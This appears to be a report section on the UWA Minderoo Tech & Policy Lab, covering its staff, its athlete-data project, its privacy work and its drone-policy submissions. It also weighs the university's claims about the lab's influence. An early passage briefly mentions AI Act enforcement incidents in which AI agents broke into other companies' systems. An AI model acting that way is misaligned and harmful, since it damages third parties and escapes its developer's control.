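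Corporate power was the common concern. Meredith Whittaker, of the network's New York centre, told the foundation that technology monopolies had more power than most nation states. She worried that "a vanishingly small number of people" had so much control over systems in medicine, criminal justice and the military. Powles's slogan in the University of Western Australia's magazine, "rules for our technological tools, not rule by our tools", was about data, surveillance and drones, though out of context it could be read as a warning about machines that escape human control.

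The university's announcement, the foundation's 2020 chapter on Frontier Technology and the lab's page do not mention loss of control over advanced AI systems. This is a little surprising, because the foundation had included it in its "Red Lines" a year earlier. The foundation did not explain the omission. The most likely reason is that Powles designed the network around researchers who studied corporate power, labour and surveillance, and the mandate followed their interests. The foundation also stressed in 2020 that the harms it described were already happening and were not "a bad sci-fi movie".

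The omission matters more now because the incidents behind the AI Act's first enforcement test involved agents that broke into other companies' systems. The lab's approach is still useful for examining who is liable for the damage and whether a company can excuse itself by blaming its software. But a regulator also has to judge whether the developer could have kept the agent under control, which the lab's mandate did not cover.

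## How the lab was organised and what it did first

Powles and Alderson ran the lab from the Law School with a small core staff, and planned to support researchers elsewhere too. By August 2021 the university had started calling them co-directors, and both of the lab's flagship projects were about sport, Alderson's field.

The team had 16 members at that point. The University of Western Australia listed research fellows, professional staff, doctoral students from Alderson's biomechanics group, and newer students of law and political economy. Three research fellows led the sport projects and related work. Jason Weber had spent 25 years as a high-performance manager in rugby union, soccer and Australian rules football. Marion Mundt applied machine learning to wearable sensors and movement analysis. Tomas Fitzgerald, who came from Notre Dame's law school, was the only lawyer of the three. This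 mix was unusual for a centre that studied the failure of law, but it meant the staff could judge for themselves whether a tracking device was useful.

At the launch, the University of Western Australia also promised fully funded doctoral scholarships and a fund for projects with leading researchers in Australia and the region. It did not give the size of the fund or explain how to apply. It named the first three outside projects in the same announcement, before the lab had opened, so they were probably not chosen by open competition.

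The lab was also supposed to coordinate the wider network as its headquarters, but in its October 2020 *Submission to National Aviation Policy Issues Paper on Emerging Aviation Technologies* it described itself more modestly, as "a core node". The lab also wrote there that it began operations in September 2020. This is better evidence than the October date on the lab's current page, because the lab wrote it within weeks of opening.

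In November 2023 the university recognised the lab as a University Strategic Research Centre. The UWA Tech & Policy Lab records this in one sentence and mentions no change in its budget, staff or leadership. It remained in the Law School. The foundation's gifts had ended by then, so the status may have mattered mainly as a sign that the university meant to keep a centre that a donor had started. The lab had dropped the donor's name between late November 2022, when it still called itself the UWA Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab, and August 2023. This was later than the foundation's 2021 report suggests.

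### The three outside projects

Kimberlee Weatherall, at the University of Sydney, was to work on new private law remedies, meaning what one person can obtain by suing another person or a company. Existing remedies for invasions of privacy were limited. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Emerging Aviation Technologies* (2020), an issues paper about drones, noted that Australians had no statutory right to sue for a serious invasion of privacy. They had to rely on older actions such as trespass or breach of confidence. Will Bateman, at the Australian National University, took on the protections that public law gives people against the state.

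The university did not mention results from either project when it reviewed the lab's first year, and the lab's current page does not list either researcher as a collaborator. Both may have published work that the lab supported, but the lab has not publicised it.

The third project, with the Australian Academy of Science, dealt with data about professional athletes, and its results are much easier to trace. The university had announced it as "externally-led", but the lab shared the leadership, and a year later the university wrote that the lab had "driven" the work.

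### Athletes as monitored workers

The lab treated professional sport as a workplace. A football club employs its players and can ask them to wear sensors in training, answer questions about their sleep and give blood. It also decides who plays and who gets a new contract, so players find it hard to refuse. Other employers were starting to monitor their staff too, and the group behind the project presented sport as a warning for them, as the title of Scimex's *Professional athletes' personal data collection highlights risks to other workplaces* shows.

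There was also a practical reason. Alderson and Weber's criticism carried some weight because they knew the field and were criticising practices in their own profession.

But athletes are an extreme case, because a club has a real interest in the condition of a player's hamstrings. Few employers could give any reason for recording an accountant's sleep. The comparison works better for warehouse workers and drivers, whose movements matter to their employers, than for most people with desk jobs.

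The academy and the lab set up a 12-member expert working group. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, chaired it, and the Australian Academy of Science's *Getting ahead of the game* (2022) names Powles as his co-chair. According to the academy's *Athlete data in professional sport*, the members included specialists in sports medicine, AI, law and social science, along with former representative athletes. Sadler reported in *Sport, data, and an unspooling privacy problem* that the group's first task was to describe what sports bodies collected at the time and what people expected of them, with recommendations for protecting athletes to follow.

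They looked at the four football codes (Australian rules, rugby league, rugby union and soccer), netball, cricket and basketball. They reviewed the scientific evidence on each type of data and what clubs did with it. The academy also surveyed people in professional sport. Answering was voluntary, and clubs with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer, so the responses could easily understate the problem.

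The university had expected the results in mid-2021, but the group published them on 13 April 2022 in a discussion paper, *Getting Ahead of the Game*, by Powles, Walsh and colleagues. The paper mainly found that the collection of personal information had grown faster over the previous decade than the proven benefit to players. Besides sensor data and video of athletes' bodies, the information covered mental health, food, sleep and menstruation. The Australian Academy of Science summarised the paper as finding that Australian sports were collecting more information than they could meaningfully deal with.

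The group also worried about who wanted the data. The University of Western Australia's account of the findings, *Has data collection from professional athletes gone too far?* (2022), says that the growing number of interested parties, especially commercial ones, had shifted the balance of risk and reward against the athletes. This seems right, since a betting company or an insurer that knows a player slept badly has no reason to help the player, whereas a coach may change the next day's training.

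The group called for legal, organisational and ethical limits on what data sports bodies collect and how they use it, and for a national conversation about where those limits should lie. That was a mild request, given that the group had also concluded that existing practice fell short of Australian law. If so, the immediate problem was enforcement, and regulators could have acted without waiting for a conversation. The finding is some of the best support for the more careful version of the lab's general complaint, that laws exist but don't govern effectively. It is much weaker support for the "legal vacuum" that Powles described at the launch. It is also limited evidence about the technology giants, since the bodies collecting the data were mostly Australian clubs and leagues.

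The lab's other flagship project was a partnership with the Australian Institute of Sport, the national body for high-performance sport, and its state and territory counterparts. The university said the partnership would "catapult" these agencies to a world-leading position in governing technologies that rely on monitoring people. The arrangement was promising because the institutes could carry out recommendations themselves, without new legislation.

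Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the Australian Sports Commission and the institute later did something similar, developing position statements and safeguards for some technologies in training programmes, covering privacy, safety and cybersecurity. The article places these steps after *Getting Ahead of the Game*, but it dates that paper to 2020, two years too early, and does not say that the paper caused them. The partnership makes some influence from the lab plausible, but its extent is unknown.

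### Privacy, government data and online abuse

According to the University of Western Australia, the lab contributed to three other policy debates in its first year, including one on reforming federal and state privacy law. Western Australia had no comprehensive privacy law of its own, according to the state Department of Transport's *Submission on the Emerging Aviation Technologies*.

The lab warned of "immense risks" in plans to share information that governments hold about citizens. It also opposed proposals to tackle online abuse by making platforms such as Facebook and Twitter police themselves, and offered what the university called "democratic-led alternatives". This second position follows from the lab's view of the industry, because it makes little sense to put platforms in charge of enforcing the law if they already escape it.

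The university called these contributions significant but did not name any law or decision they had changed. It made much bolder claims about drones.

### What the lab proposed for drones

In August 2021 the university wrote that the lab had "successfully motivated a wholesale pivot" in national drone policy. It said the Commonwealth had at first focused on promoting the industry, but would now coordinate national, state and local rules to protect amenity, security, safety and privacy. The government published its own papers and most of the submissions it received, so readers can check this claim.

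The government did begin with industry in mind. Michael McCormack, the responsible minister, said in his press release *The sky's the limit for the electric age of aviation* (2020) that its purpose was to encourage the uptake of drones and electric air taxis. The issues paper he released, from the Australian Department of Infrastructure, gave certainty for investors as the reason for a national policy and added that the policy would "also" include measures to limit risks to the community.

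Fitzgerald led the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab's reply, dated 31 October 2020, the last day for comments. The lab objected that the department had treated the public as an afterthought. It argued that people accept the noise of a helicopter at a trauma hospital because they think the benefit is worth it, and that they might reasonably decide otherwise about a helicopter carrying pizza. The lab wanted each community to decide whether to accept the noise, while the department had assumed that the public needed only to understand its purpose.

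The legal part of the argument ran as follows:

1. Under section 109 of the Australian constitution, a Commonwealth law overrides a state law that is inconsistent with it. Some lawyers had concluded that council rules about drones could therefore be invalid.
2. In 2019, in a case involving a ballooning company, the High Court held that the Commonwealth's aviation laws did not cover the whole field. A Northern Territory law on workplace safety could apply alongside them.
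3. By the same reasoning, state and council rules on the effects of drones could stand.
4. The Commonwealth could try to take over the whole subject, but no single constitutional power clearly allowed it to. It would have to combine several, and would probably face long and expensive litigation.

The lab concluded that local communities should make the rules for drones and the Commonwealth should publish them. It proposed adding every council's rules to the digital traffic system the government was already planning for drones, so that operators could look up what applied along a route. Commercial and recreational flights would be illegal wherever nobody had permitted them. The states would mostly regulate drones used by police and emergency services.

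Under this plan, Burwood, a council area in Sydney, could vote to allow drone deliveries and still receive none from outside if the councils surrounding it all banned drones. The lab therefore wanted marked corridors in which drones could cross areas that otherwise prohibited them.

Some of the seven recommendations were weaker. The lab complained that the department wanted only to "encourage" best practice when it should require it, but the lab's proposed replacement, "facilitate", would not make it a requirement either.

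### Was there a wholesale pivot?

The Australian Department of Infrastructure published the government's policy in May 2021, in its *National Emerging Aviation Technologies Policy Statement* (2021). The best evidence for the university's claim is the Drone Rule Management System, a new part of the plan. It would collect Commonwealth, state, territory and local government rules on noise, privacy, security, the environment and cultural sites, and give operators one place to find them. Councils would also be able to choose among standard noise limits for particular areas. The system is close to the lab's idea of a national platform for local rules. It was also a real change from the earlier paper, which had said very little about councils.

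But the department did not give local communities the control the lab wanted for them. A government body that wanted a restriction would have to apply for it, and a Commonwealth agency could accept, amend or reject the request. Every rule had to restrict drones as little as possible. The department did not adopt the lab's proposal to make flights illegal by default.

The government also continued to promote the drone industry. It said it would apply its principles "through a lens of enabling" drone operations and encouraging investment. It forecast a benefit of A$14.5 billion to the economy over 20 years, and announced partnerships with companies to support manufacturing and new services. In *Australia leading the digital revolution in aviation* (2021), the minister, Michael McCormack, presented the policy as a source of jobs.

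Coordination had also been proposed before 2021. The issues paper suggested national approaches to noise, privacy, security and wildlife, with the department coordinating the work across governments. The Australian Association for Unmanned Systems, the drone companies' main lobby group, supported this in its *Submission to Australian Government Emerging Aviation Technologies National Aviation Policy Issues Paper* (2020) as a way to avoid inconsistent rules. The university treated coordination as the opposite of industry promotion, but a company that flies across many council areas can benefit greatly from one set of coordinated rules.

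The lab's submission is number 40 of the 60 entries in the government's list of responses, *National Aviation Policy Issues Paper*, which also includes Uber, Boeing, Qantas and Google's sister company Wing. Two days before the lab's submission, the mayor of Fremantle had made much the same proposal, asking the Commonwealth to let councils keep making rules and to feed those rules into a national digital platform (City of Fremantle, 2020). The mayors of Melville and Bassendean, also in Western Australia, sent an almost identical letter a few days later, *Local Government Response to the National Aviation Policy Issues Paper* (Gear and McLennan, 2020).

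The letters and the lab's submission are very similar. Both call councils the "first port of call" for complaints, argue that the lowest practicable level of government should decide, and object to the same passages of the issues paper. The lab also used Fremantle and Melville as examples. The mayors and the lab had probably been in contact, though none of the documents mentions it. If the lab helped to organise the letters, it had more influence than its submission suggests.

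Larger governments mostly wanted the Commonwealth in charge. The ACT Government (2020), which governs Canberra, had the most experience of delivery drones, because Wing had been testing them there since 2018. It argued that only the Commonwealth should make laws about navigable airspace, although states and territories would keep some powers over operators and launch sites. The NSW Government's *Emerging Aviation Technologies National Aviation Policy* (2020) asked for a nationally consistent framework and a central system to control no-fly areas. Even WALGA, which represents Western Australia's councils, accepted a leading role for the Commonwealth, and said in *Emerging Aviation Technologies* that councils lacked the tools to handle complaints about noise and privacy.

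The department adopted the part of the lab's plan that had wide support, a shared system for rules, and left out the part that few others wanted. The lab may have helped persuade the department to include councils in that system. The department did not completely change its approach, and its papers do not credit the lab with any change.

The lab's later work is hard to reconcile with the claim. In November 2022 the government asked for comments on draft planning guidelines for drone deliveries. The lab wrote in its *Response to the Infrastructure Planning Guidelines for Drone Delivery Services* that the drafters had listened to "a narrow set of industry and government voices". The drafters had spent 14 months consulting industry without meaningful involvement from citizens. Powles and Smith (2022) made a similar complaint to the general public in *When it comes to delivery drones*, accusing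 the government of selling "a pipe dream".

This second submission was more practical than the first. The lab asked planners to distinguish occasional medical deliveries from constant deliveries of coffee and fast food. It warned against drawing national lessons from Wing, whose trials Google's wider business subsidised. It also examined the A$14.5 billion forecast, which the government was still using, and found that the figure covered every use of drones. In the underlying report, Deloitte valued the food delivery market at only A$0.26 billion, against more than A$5.5 billion for military and industrial uses.

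After two years, the lab's main request was still that communities decide whether to have delivery drones at all. It complained that the government had not followed earlier advice to put communities at the centre of its policy. The advice it cited included its own submission of October 2020, which the university had credited with the pivot.
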